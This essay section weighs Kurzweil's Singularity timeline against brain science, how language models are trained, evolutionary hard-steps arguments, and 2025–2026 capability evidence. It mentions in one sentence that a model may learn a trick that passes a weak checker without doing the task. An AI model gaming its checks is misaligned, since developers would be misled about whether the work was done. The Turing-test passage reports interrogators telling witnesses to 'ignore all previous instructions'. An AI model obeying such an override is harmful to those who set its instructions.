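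The growth rates give a rough idea of the time needed. If researchers could collect all the data for a fly today and needed 620,000 times that capacity for a human, they would reach it in about 19 years if capacity doubled every year, 50 years if it grew a hundredfold every 17 years, and 80 years if it grew fivefold per decade. More money or a new method could shorten this a lot. But recording from a living human brain raises physical and ethical problems that do not arise with flies, so researchers will probably have to infer much of its activity from its structure, which they do not yet know how to do.

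The 2025 summary suggests that emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within a decade, for a few hundred million dollars each. *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from the Allen Institute, which Paul Allen founded, calls a human emulation "a matter of when, not if", but puts it a few decades away. That is more optimistic than Allen was, but still much later than Kurzweil's date of 2029.

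### Whether copying produced today's AI

Developers built today's AI by training networks on data, without using scans or wiring diagrams of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs. In their example, a language model trained on somebody's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but would probably make something up if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary. An emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

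Artificial neural networks take their general idea from neuroscience. They descend from a simplified neuron that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described in 1943, which adds up weighted inputs and fires above a threshold. Backpropagation, the method that made such networks useful, adjusts a network's connections by working backwards from its errors. It has a weaker connection to biology, and Kurzweil himself wrote in 2005 that it was not a feasible account of how real brains learn.

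Kurzweil and his critics Allen and Greaves both assumed that people could not create the software for a Singularity without a deep understanding of the mind. Kurzweil thought neuroscientists would provide that understanding in time, while his critics thought they would not. The critics were right about neuroscience, but they also dismissed building AI from scratch, which is how AI has since advanced furthest. Kurzweil expected engineers to combine lessons from the brain with other methods, although he thought the lessons from the brain would matter most.

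The slow progress of brain science is therefore weak evidence against human-level machines by 2029. It is stronger evidence against Kurzweil's date for the merger, because connecting billions of neurons to a computer would require both the nanobots and much of the knowledge that his plan was supposed to produce.

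## Training machines, and what evolution suggests about the difficulty

Since the 1950s, researchers who build AI without copying the brain have either written rules for solving a problem or let a machine learn its own method from examples. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, taught Kurzweil to call these the symbolic and connectionist approaches. The symbolic approach dominated for decades, but most of today's AI learns from examples. Its developers did not need to fully understand the brain, or even their own programs, to build it.

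### The limits of hand-written rules

MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, diagnosed infectious diseases and recommended treatments. Kurzweil reproduces one of its rules, which applies to meningitis: if the infection is fungal, the stained culture shows no organisms, the patient has been to an area where a certain other fungus is common, and three further conditions hold, there is "suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.5, that the fungus cryptococcus is not the cause. In 1979 a team of experts compared MYCIN with human doctors and found that it did at least as well as any of them.

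Programs like this worked only in narrow fields. When programmers corrected one mistake, the correction tended to cause new mistakes in other situations. Kurzweil calls this limit the "complexity ceiling" and explains it by counting the places where a set of rules can go wrong. A rule can fail by itself, and any combination of rules can fail because its members interact badly. Each of n rules is either in a combination or out of it, which makes 2ⁿ combinations, or 2ⁿ − 1 without the empty one. Three rules A, B and C have

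2³ − 1 = 7

possible failure points: A, B, C, AB, AC, BC and ABC. Ten rules have 1,023, and a hundred have more than 10³⁰.

Most of these combinations are harmless, and many would never come up in a real case. But Kurzweil's argument requires only a tiny fraction of them to cause trouble. If they do, adding a new rule will eventually create more problems than it solves.

Learning from examples probably did better than hand-written rules because of how people correct the two kinds of system. A programmer repairs one rule at a time and cannot foresee every effect on the others. Training adjusts all of a neural network's connections together and tests them against an enormous number of examples. The number of possible interactions does not explain the difference, because a large network has billions of connections, which can interact in vastly more ways than MYCIN's rules.

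Writing rules also requires somebody to state what people know. In 1984 Douglas Lenat and his colleagues began Cyc, a project to write down common sense as rules, such as that a dropped egg will break. There are millions of these facts, and people rarely write them down because everybody already knows them. With a neural network, developers can solve a problem without knowing the rules for solving it, but as a result they often can't say how the network reached its answer.

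### How developers train a model

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers. In the simplest networks, each unit works like McCulloch and Pitts's model neuron, which multiplies each input by the strength of its connection and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. These strengths, called weights, usually start at random values, so an untrained network gives random answers.

A single layer of such units cannot do some very simple things, such as detecting that exactly one of two inputs is on. Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) proved limits of this kind, and according to Kurzweil it ended most of the funding for neural networks. Adding a layer removes this particular limit. One unit in the added layer fires when at least one input is on, and another fires when both are. The output unit fires when the first of these units fires and the second does not.

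Developers make a modern language model in four stages:

1. They choose a design for the network, including how many layers it has, and set its weights at random.
2. They train it to predict text. The network reads part of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Backpropagation then works out which way to move each weight so that the token that really came next would have been more probable, and the training program moves every weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.
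3. They train it to answer questions and follow instructions, using example answers and people's judgements of which answers are better.
4. They give it tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. The model makes many attempts at each, a program marks them, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards.

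The usual penalty for a prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The penalty is about 2.3 if p is 10 per cent, 0.7 if p is 50 per cent, and zero if p is 100 per cent. Nobody has to label the examples, because the next token in the text is the answer, so developers can use much of what people have written.

Learning to predict text can teach a model to reason, because some text is hard to predict without reasoning. A model can continue "The capital of France is" by recalling a fact, but to continue "17 × 24 =" it must either have memorised that product or have a way to multiply. No model could memorise every product, so training favours weights that do some of the calculation.

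Reinforcement learning then turns occasional successes into regular ones. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5 of 100 attempts. Training strengthens whatever the five had in common, and the model might succeed 10 times in the next hundred. If every attempt fails, there is nothing to strengthen, so developers have to choose problems that the model can sometimes solve. They also need a reliable checker. A program can check a sum or run code, but it can't easily assess the quality of a business plan. A poorly designed checker may reward a model for a trick that passes the test without doing the task.

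A machine that learns from people can surpass them. Kurzweil describes experiments in which only 60 per cent of the training labels were correct, yet the networks reached an accuracy well over 90 per cent. Random errors largely cancel out, but errors that most people share do not, so a model that only predicts human text will tend to pick them up. Reinforcement learning can correct these shared errors where answers can be checked without relying on human opinion.

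### What training must achieve

For this method to reach human-level reasoning, developers need enough examples of every kind of intellectual work. People have written a great deal about mathematics and programming, where computers can also generate new problems, but much less about how to manage a difficult colleague or notice that an experiment is going wrong. The results of such work may also take months to appear, which makes rewards slow and expensive to obtain.

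The model must also generalise, which means succeeding on problems unlike those in its training. A high score on an old examination is weak evidence of this, because the questions and answers may have been in the training data, so new problems are a better test. Generalisation must also extend across fields, because reinforcement learning directly improves performance only on tasks whose results someone can check. If practice at proving theorems also makes a model better at planning, developers need far fewer kinds of training.

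Finally, human workers keep learning on the job, while a model's weights normally stop changing when its training ends. The model can use a manual or its own notes when they are included in its input, but using them doesn't change its weights. According to The Decoder, a panel of 24 AI researchers listed the inability to learn continuously among the main weaknesses of AI systems in 2025, along with poor long-term planning and the lack of a structured memory for events.

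This weakness would matter a lot for replacing an employee who needs a year to learn a job, but it matters less for Good's intelligence explosion. A model that could not change its own weights might still design and train a successor that had learned more.

### Whether scaling is enough

AI developers use "scaling" to mean making networks larger and training them with more data and computing power. If scaling current methods is enough to reach human-level reasoning, the first step towards the Singularity mainly requires money and engineering. If not, it also requires a discovery, which is much harder to plan for a particular date.

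One argument that scaling is enough is that its results are predictable. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as its size, data and computing power increase. Developers could therefore estimate how well a larger model would predict text before they built it. But each further reduction in error by the same proportion requires multiplying the computing power again, so progress becomes very expensive. The curve also measures only how well a model predicts text, and nobody can use it to tell when a model will be able to run a research project.

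Kurzweil relies more on history. Between 1969 and 2016, computing power per dollar grew about 2.8 billion times, and the many-layered networks that Rosenblatt had proposed began to solve problems that no earlier method had solved. On this view, Rosenblatt's basic idea was right and needed only better hardware.

Experts have also thought that a task required new ideas when it did not. Kurzweil recalls that in October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, an AI expert at MIT, said machines would need another cycle of basic research before they could describe the content of an image. Poggio expected this to take at least two decades. The following month, Google presented a system that could do it. Kurzweil chose this example to support his argument, so it does not show how often such judgements are wrong, but it is a good reason to distrust those based only on how hard a task seems.

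Many researchers nevertheless doubted that scaling would be enough. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for its report *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. TechSpot reported that 76 per cent thought adding computing power and data to current models was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or surpasses human cognition. According to HackSignal's *AI Researchers Challenge Industry's Compute-Heavy Path to AGI*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called the heavy emphasis on scaling without a deeper understanding of AI systems "misplaced". HackSignal also names Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as still advocating scaling.

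Landymore reports in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* that the survey question was about "scaling up" current approaches. A person could therefore answer "very unlikely" and still expect human-level AI within ten years, if they also expected somebody to find the missing ideas. The respondents were also not a random sample of the field. Teun van der Weij notes in a LessWrong post that 67 per cent were academics and 19 per cent worked for companies. Academics have less money at stake in scaling, but they also have less experience with the largest models.

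It is also unclear what counts as a new approach. In 2025 OpenAI and others were already letting models work longer on a problem before answering, a technique developers call test-time compute. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, warned that this was unlikely to be a complete solution, according to HackSignal. Two survey respondents could agree on the facts and still give opposite answers because one regards test-time compute as more scaling and the other regards it as a new method.

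In 2026, models trained by these methods solved famous open problems in mathematics. They could not have copied the solutions from their training data, because nobody had found them. This is strong evidence that the models can generalise, and it rules out the view that networks trained on human text can only rearrange what people have already written. It is weaker evidence about work that has no reliable checker, because mathematics is the field where answers are easiest to check. It also does not show that scale alone was responsible, since developers improved their training methods at the same time.

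### The argument from evolution

If nobody can say how much is still missing, it would help to know how hard human-level intelligence is to produce by any method. Only evolution has produced it so far. Chalmers argues that if evolution did so without foresight, people should be able to produce it much faster by using their own intelligence. Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before engineers managed it.

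Chalmers grants that the argument fails if evolution needed an enormous amount of luck. He finds this implausible and adds a condition to the premise to rule out that case. But the condition itself needs defending, because people would find that evolution had produced intelligence however much luck it had needed.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012) illustrate this problem with two imaginary cases in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* In one, brains improve smoothly towards human-level intelligence, and most planets with life eventually produce it. In the other, workable designs are so rare that only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ produces it. In either case, anyone who evolves to ask how hard it is to evolve intelligence lives on a planet where evolution succeeded. They call this an observation selection effect. It makes our own existence a poor basis for estimating how likely intelligence is to evolve,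 just as asking only lottery winners whether they won would be a poor way to estimate the odds of a lottery.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the disagreement with a story in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. The people live in separate numbered rooms, and one of them learns that her room is among the first ten.

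Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, she should reason as if she were a random member of whatever group exists. She was certain to be in one of the first ten rooms after heads but had only a 1 in 100 chance after tails, so the probability of heads is now 100/101. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, she should also favour possibilities in which more people exist. That makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before she sees her room number. The evidence from the number cancels this, so heads and tails are equally probable.

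Applied to evolution, the Self-Indication Assumption supports nearly everything Chalmers wants to show. There would be vastly more observers if intelligence evolved easily, so our existence would be overwhelming evidence against the one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ case. But anyone who accepts this has to draw a very strong conclusion about biology without any biological evidence. If they gave any probability above zero to the world containing infinitely many observers like them, they must also become certain that it does. Most people seem unlikely to accept these consequences.

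Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, we have to rely more on the fossil record to judge how hard intelligence is to evolve. We could not be here to study evolution unless every step on the way to humans had taken place, but this selection effect does not apply to octopuses. Their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, and they have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants also evolved intelligence separately. In one experiment, a crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube.

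These cases suggest that complex learning was not especially hard to evolve once animals had simple nervous systems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls this evidence unbiased, which is slightly too strong. Shulman and Bostrom point out that all these animals inherited nervous systems, and perhaps other useful features that nobody has noticed, from the same ancestor. Evolving those traits in the first place could have taken extraordinary luck. None of the animals reached human-level intelligence, so that last step might still be the hard one. However, a second technological species would have had trouble evolving once humans dominated the planet.

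### Carter's hard steps

The timing of evolution's main events is some further evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared rather late in the period when the Earth can support life. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, he reasoned, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger planet. But if it usually takes far longer than a planet stays habitable, it will tend to appear late on the few planets where it evolves at all. He concluded that intelligent life is probably very rare.

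In his model, evolution must complete several hard steps in order. A step is hard if its average waiting time is much longer than the whole period available. On planets that complete all n steps within a window T, the steps fall on average T/(n + 1) apart, with the same average gap at the beginning and the end. If the window is 5 billion years and there are four hard steps, the average gap is

5 billion ÷ (4 + 1) = 1 billion years.

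The steps then occur on average after 1, 2, 3 and 4 billion years, which leaves 1 billion years before the planet becomes uninhabitable.

The gaps do not depend on how hard each step is. A single step with an average waiting time of 100 billion years would happen within the 5-billion-year window on about 5 per cent of planets. With an average waiting time of a trillion years, it would happen on about 0.5 per cent. In each case, the chance of the step happening stays nearly constant throughout the window. On the planets where it does happen, it is therefore about equally likely to come early or late, and its average date is about 2.5 billion years into the window.

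The same reasoning works for several steps. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, shows that the chance of completing n hard steps by time t is proportional to tⁿ times the product of the steps' rates. Dividing this by the chance of completing them by time T gives the timing on successful planets. The rates cancel, leaving (t/T)ⁿ. Four steps, each expected to take 100 billion years, would all be completed on about one planet in 4 million. If one step were ten times as hard, about one planet in 40 million would succeed, but the fossils on those planets would have the same dates.

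The economist Robin Hanson compares this to picking locks by trial and error. Shulman and Bostrom quote his example, in which five locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, but each person has one hour to open all of them. Among the people who succeed, the three hardest locks take about equally long. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would seem to take 0.2 or 0.3 hours, because only people who opened every lock within the hour are counted.

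The timing of evolution on Earth can suggest how many hard steps it involved. Carter first assumed that the Earth would stay habitable for about 10 billion years. Humans appeared about halfway through, which fits one or two hard steps. Later climate research suggested that only about a billion years remain, so humans arrived after roughly five-sixths of the habitable window. On average, the last of n hard steps should come after n/(n + 1) of the window, which equals five-sixths when n is 5. Carter prefers five or six steps, including the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and large animals. The dates of individual steps vary by about as much as the average gap between steps, so one planet's history is weak evidence for an exact number.

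The timing of intelligence on Earth is better evidence against a very large number of hard steps than against a few. Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps, only 21 per cent of the planets that produce intelligence would do so as early as Earth did. With hundreds, almost none would. Catastrophes can undo a step, and Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall add this possibility to the model in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*. Shulman and Bostrom accept that Carter's version may therefore undercount the hard steps, but they think the error is modest.

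They also infer that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the 6 million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated. This is encouraging for AI developers, who do not need to repeat the origin of life or of complex cells, but a single step could be almost arbitrarily hard without leaving any sign in the dates.

### A planet that had to become ready

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there may have been no hard steps. Carter had said it was difficult to think of any reason why intelligence should have been delayed if it was easy to evolve. Mills and colleagues answer that it was delayed because the Earth could not support the organisms in question for most of its history.

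Oxygen is their clearest example. People living permanently at the highest altitudes show that humans need at least 53 to 59 per cent of the present level. The atmosphere did not reliably contain that much until about 400 million years ago, so the Earth has been fit for humans for only about 9 per cent of its history. Open fires need about 88 per cent. On this account, humans appeared fairly soon after the atmosphere could support them.

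Some of the steps seem to have happened only once, and biologists often take this as a sign that a step was improbable. Mills and colleagues offer several other explanations. The first organisms to evolve an innovation may have filled all the available space and kept later ones out. They may also have changed the environment so that no others could repeat the step, as when photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen and ended the conditions in which life began. Or the step may have happened many times, and all but one line died out.

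An amoeba called *Paulinella* makes the last possibility easier to believe. Its ancestors acquired photosynthetic structures from bacteria only 90 to 140 million years ago. Plants got theirs in an earlier event, involving different bacteria, that biologists long treated as unique. Scientists know of three living photosynthetic *Paulinella* species, compared with over 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had lived and died out a billion years ago, researchers would almost certainly never have found out.

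Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted Carter. Hanson, in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, accepts that environmental conditions might have delayed any one step, but objects that Mills and colleagues leave the overall pattern unexplained. The major changes are spaced roughly evenly, and the gaps are about as long as the habitable time that remains. Carter's model predicts this pattern, which would be a remarkable coincidence without hard steps. Hanson also thinks that the lack of visible alien civilisations requires something very improbable somewhere, though *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* treats this as support for hard steps, not proof.

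Hanson's point about spacing is fair, but a handful of very uncertain dates from one planet are weak evidence. Mills and colleagues have the stronger case on mechanism, at least for the steps that need oxygen. They suggest that observations of other planets could help decide the question. Oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on old Earth-like planets if their account is right and rare if photosynthesis was a hard step.

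The two accounts differ less in their implications for AI than they seem to. If Mills and colleagues are right, human intelligence was a fairly likely result of suitable conditions, which supports Chalmers. If Carter is right, most of the hard steps may have come before brains existed. The argument from evolution becomes much weaker only if the brain itself needed great luck to evolve.

Even if evolution produced intelligence only by great luck, today's developers do not need the same luck, because they train their models on text written by people and so start from the products of an existing intelligence. The selection effect is a much more serious problem for anyone who hopes to evolve intelligence from nothing inside a computer.

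### Evolution's total computation as an upper estimate

Shulman and Bostrom estimated what repeating evolution would cost. They assumed that all the animals alive at any time have about 10²⁵ neurons between them, and that a computer would have to run through a billion years of evolution in one year. With a simple model that takes 1,000 operations per second for each neuron, this requires

10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ operations per second.

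Using other neuron models, Shulman and Bostrom got a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of the time could perform 10¹⁶. Engineers could save a great deal of computation by selecting only for intelligence, since evolution also selected for other traits, such as resistance to parasites. Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether the saving would be a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

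In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used a similar calculation in a draft report that became very influential among AI forecasters. According to Epoch AI, a research group, her framework treats computing power as the main bottleneck and estimates how much of it developers would need to train transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. She compared several biological quantities, and the one based on evolution was the highest.

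According to CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, she assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode, a tiny worm. Together they performed about 10²⁵ operations per second. Over the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons, the total comes to

10²⁵ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ operations.

Shulman and Bostrom's figures for simple neurons imply about 3,000 times as many operations, partly because they deliberately used a high estimate of the number of neurons. Cotra gave the evolution estimate only 10 per cent of the weight in her forecast because she expected developers to need much less computation.

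*Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* points out that treating 10⁴¹ operations as an upper limit assumes that computing power is the main obstacle and that AI laboratories are not much less efficient than nature. Critics added that evolution tested animals in a physical world, which a computer would have to simulate. The selection effect could also raise the estimate. If only one planet in a million produces intelligence, a developer who copied evolution would need about a million attempts, and the expected total would be 10⁴⁷ operations.

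Developers have come nowhere near the limit. Google's 2022 language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Colossus, at its mid-2025 size, would need about 16 trillion years to perform 10⁴¹ operations. Because the AI of 2026 has used only a minute fraction of evolution's total, the estimate is now mainly of historical interest.

Cotra also considered the computation that one human brain performs in a lifetime. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second, thirty years come to about 10²⁴ operations. PaLM's training used more than that, and PaLM was not a human-level machine. However, a child starts with a brain that evolution has already designed, while a network starts with random weights.

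## How close machines are to human-level reasoning

The amount of computation that went into a machine does not show how well it reasons, so researchers have to test what it can do. The oldest test is Turing's, and language models have now passed a short version of it.

### The Turing test in five minutes

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 students and 158 online workers. An interrogator held two typed conversations side by side, one with a person and one with a machine. After at most five minutes, the interrogator had to say which was the person. These are the results of 1,023 games:

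| Machine | Games in which the interrogator took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a character | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, told to play a character | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, no character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no character | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no character | 21% |

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human more often than the 50 per cent expected from random guessing, so they found it more convincing than the real people it was up against. GPT-4.5 was instructed to play an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang and mostly replies in fewer than five words. It was also instructed not to pretend to know much about the world.

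Turing expected that by about 2000, interrogators would correctly identify the machine no more than 70 per cent of the time. Interrogators correctly identified GPT-4.5 in 27 per cent of games when it played a character and 64 per cent when it did not. Both results meet Turing's threshold, about 25 years later than he expected.

The result is weak evidence about reasoning. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They did best when they said something strange or tried a known trick against language models, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. When they judged a witness to be human because it did not know something, they were usually right, so a machine could lose by being too well informed. Jones and Bergen call the test a measure of humanlikeness rather than intelligence.

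### The bet with Mitch Kapor

The rules of the bet on the 2029 date, which Kurzweil (2002) published in *A wager on the Turing test*, are much stricter. A committee made up of Kurzweil, Kapor and a neutral third member, or people standing in for them, chooses three judges and three human competitors whom the judges do not know. Each judge interviews the computer and the three people by text for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of interviews. The computer must then meet two conditions:

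- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
- The judges rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

The bet is a better test of reasoning and memory than the 2025 experiment. In the experiment's typical game, the participants exchanged eight messages in about four minutes. At that pace, a two-hour interview for the bet would contain about 230 messages, which would give a judge time to teach the candidate an invented game or return to something it said an hour earlier. The committee can also pick judges who know how language models go wrong.

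The bet is still open. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) puts the stake at $20,000 and reports that Kurzweil did not accept an earlier claim that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed Turing's test. He expected a long period of such dubious claims. Barnett's question on the forecasting website Metaculus, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), uses these rules, and forecasters there put the chance at 85 per cent in October 2025.

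### How long a task a machine can finish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, tests whether models can do work rather than whether they can seem human. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with colleagues there, paid people with the right skills to do a set of mostly software tasks, timed them, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. They introduced a measure called the time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

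Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes how the calculation works. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. Such a curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If b were 1, the model would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon. A long horizon can therefore go with fairly modest reliability.

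In March 2025, the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If the 2025 trend had continued, the horizon would have reached about six hours by then.

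The figure of 27 hours is much less certain than the trend. Timing people on very long tasks is expensive, and METR (2026) noted in January that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but that a systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, the true value of a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

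Multiplying a task's length by the same factor also does not always add the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models' time horizons had passed 30 minutes by early 2025 and have grown faster since, so this correction makes recent progress look more impressive.

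A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble ordinary work. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. METR has since added tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports two examples. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. METR still rated newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so the bar is presumably lower than being useful.

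Data from inside AI companies also suggest that models complete shorter tasks in real work than METR's scale indicates. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these data with estimates on METR's scale for the same models. At 80 per cent reliability, the estimated task length was 33 times what OpenAI observed on its employees' real work and 41 times what Google observed. These ratios are rough, because the estimates on METR's scale are extrapolations and some of the work employees give the models may be impossible. But there is also a gap at 50 per cent reliability. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that its agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a horizon of around three hours on OpenAI's own research, roughly a ninth of METR's highest figure.

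### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects that professionals had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, game development and video production. People judged the best agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's on 2.5 per cent of the projects.

Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 at high effort. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21 per cent. By then, the first result was a poor guide to whether AI could be useful for whole projects.

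Even the best model fails nearly six projects in ten, and a freelancer who failed that often would soon lose their clients. But the index is harsh in one respect, because the original professional's work meets the standard automatically, whereas a second professional given the same project might sometimes fall short of the first. The index also compares the model with specialists. An architect can design a house but probably cannot animate a film, and it is hard to imagine one person who could do 41 per cent of the projects in all these fields. The model is less reliable than specialists in their own fields, but it can do some of the work in many more fields.

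### Forecasting

A model cannot answer questions about future events by repeating what it has read. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that AI systems took the first two places that September in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to both people and machines. No AI had won the contest before.

Metaculus also compares teams of equal size. In Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), which covers questions from May to August, ten professional forecasters led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but a year before that the professionals led by 20 points.

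Forecasters have to judge which facts are relevant, how much weight to give them and how confident to be. The results therefore count against the idea that machines reason well only where they can check each step. But models did much worse on METR's evaluation-design task, which lacked the clear question and eventual clear answer that Metaculus provides.

### Open problems in mathematics

The most striking evidence comes from mathematics. In 1946 Paul Erdős made a conjecture about how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved it, using ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof from an AI model.

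Much larger results followed within months. In September OpenAI announced that it had used as many as 10,000 AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. On 6 October it released 372 results at once. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 open problems, so the model made progress on roughly 9 per cent. Of the 372 results, 63 per cent solved the whole problem and another 27 per cent solved special cases. Each result took on average about as much computing as three hours' use of an ordinary paid chatbot, costing very roughly $100 to $1,000. In November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed.

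In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the pseudonymous writer djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. djbinder found no sign that AI succeeds mainly by searching for counterexamples, which can be easier than proving that something always holds. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of people's results over the previous decade.

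By this measure, machines are well above the best human experts. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, accepts that the achievements are impressive but denies that proving theorems is the heart of mathematics. He gives the example of Niels Henrik Abel, who proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree, and Évariste Galois, who later explained why in terms of the symmetries of the solutions. Galois's theory transformed algebra, while mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's original proof. Klainerman thinks AI has done work like Abel's but has not shown that it can do work like Galois's.

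He is right that a solved problem and a new theory are different achievements, but the proofs do contain new ideas. One of the October results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) reports the reaction of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for as long as he has known her. She said the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", and also that nobody could read the paper without help from AI. The model's proof was original but very badly explained. Explaining results well is part of a mathematician's job, so even here machines do not do all of the work.

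Klainerman's standard is also very high. Hardly any mathematicians have founded a theory as important as Galois's, so a machine could equal nearly all of them without founding one.

### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or board games, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution, which had hundreds of millions of years to refine sight and movement but hardly any time to refine abstract thought. Seeing feels easy to people only because a large part of the brain does it unconsciously.

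Training data offer a second explanation, since nobody writes down how hard to squeeze a ripe tomato.

A machine that could prove the Riemann hypothesis but could not reliably clear a table would fit Moravec's paradox well. Driverless cars fit it less well, because driving depends on the skills that Moravec thought were hard for machines. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the company's cars give more than half a million rides a week. In Waymo's analysis of over 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

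The same cars can fail in ways few people would. In November 2026 California barred them from freeways after several drove into a section closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. Machines now see and steer well enough to be safer than people in normal traffic, so the remaining difficulty seems to be understanding unusual situations.

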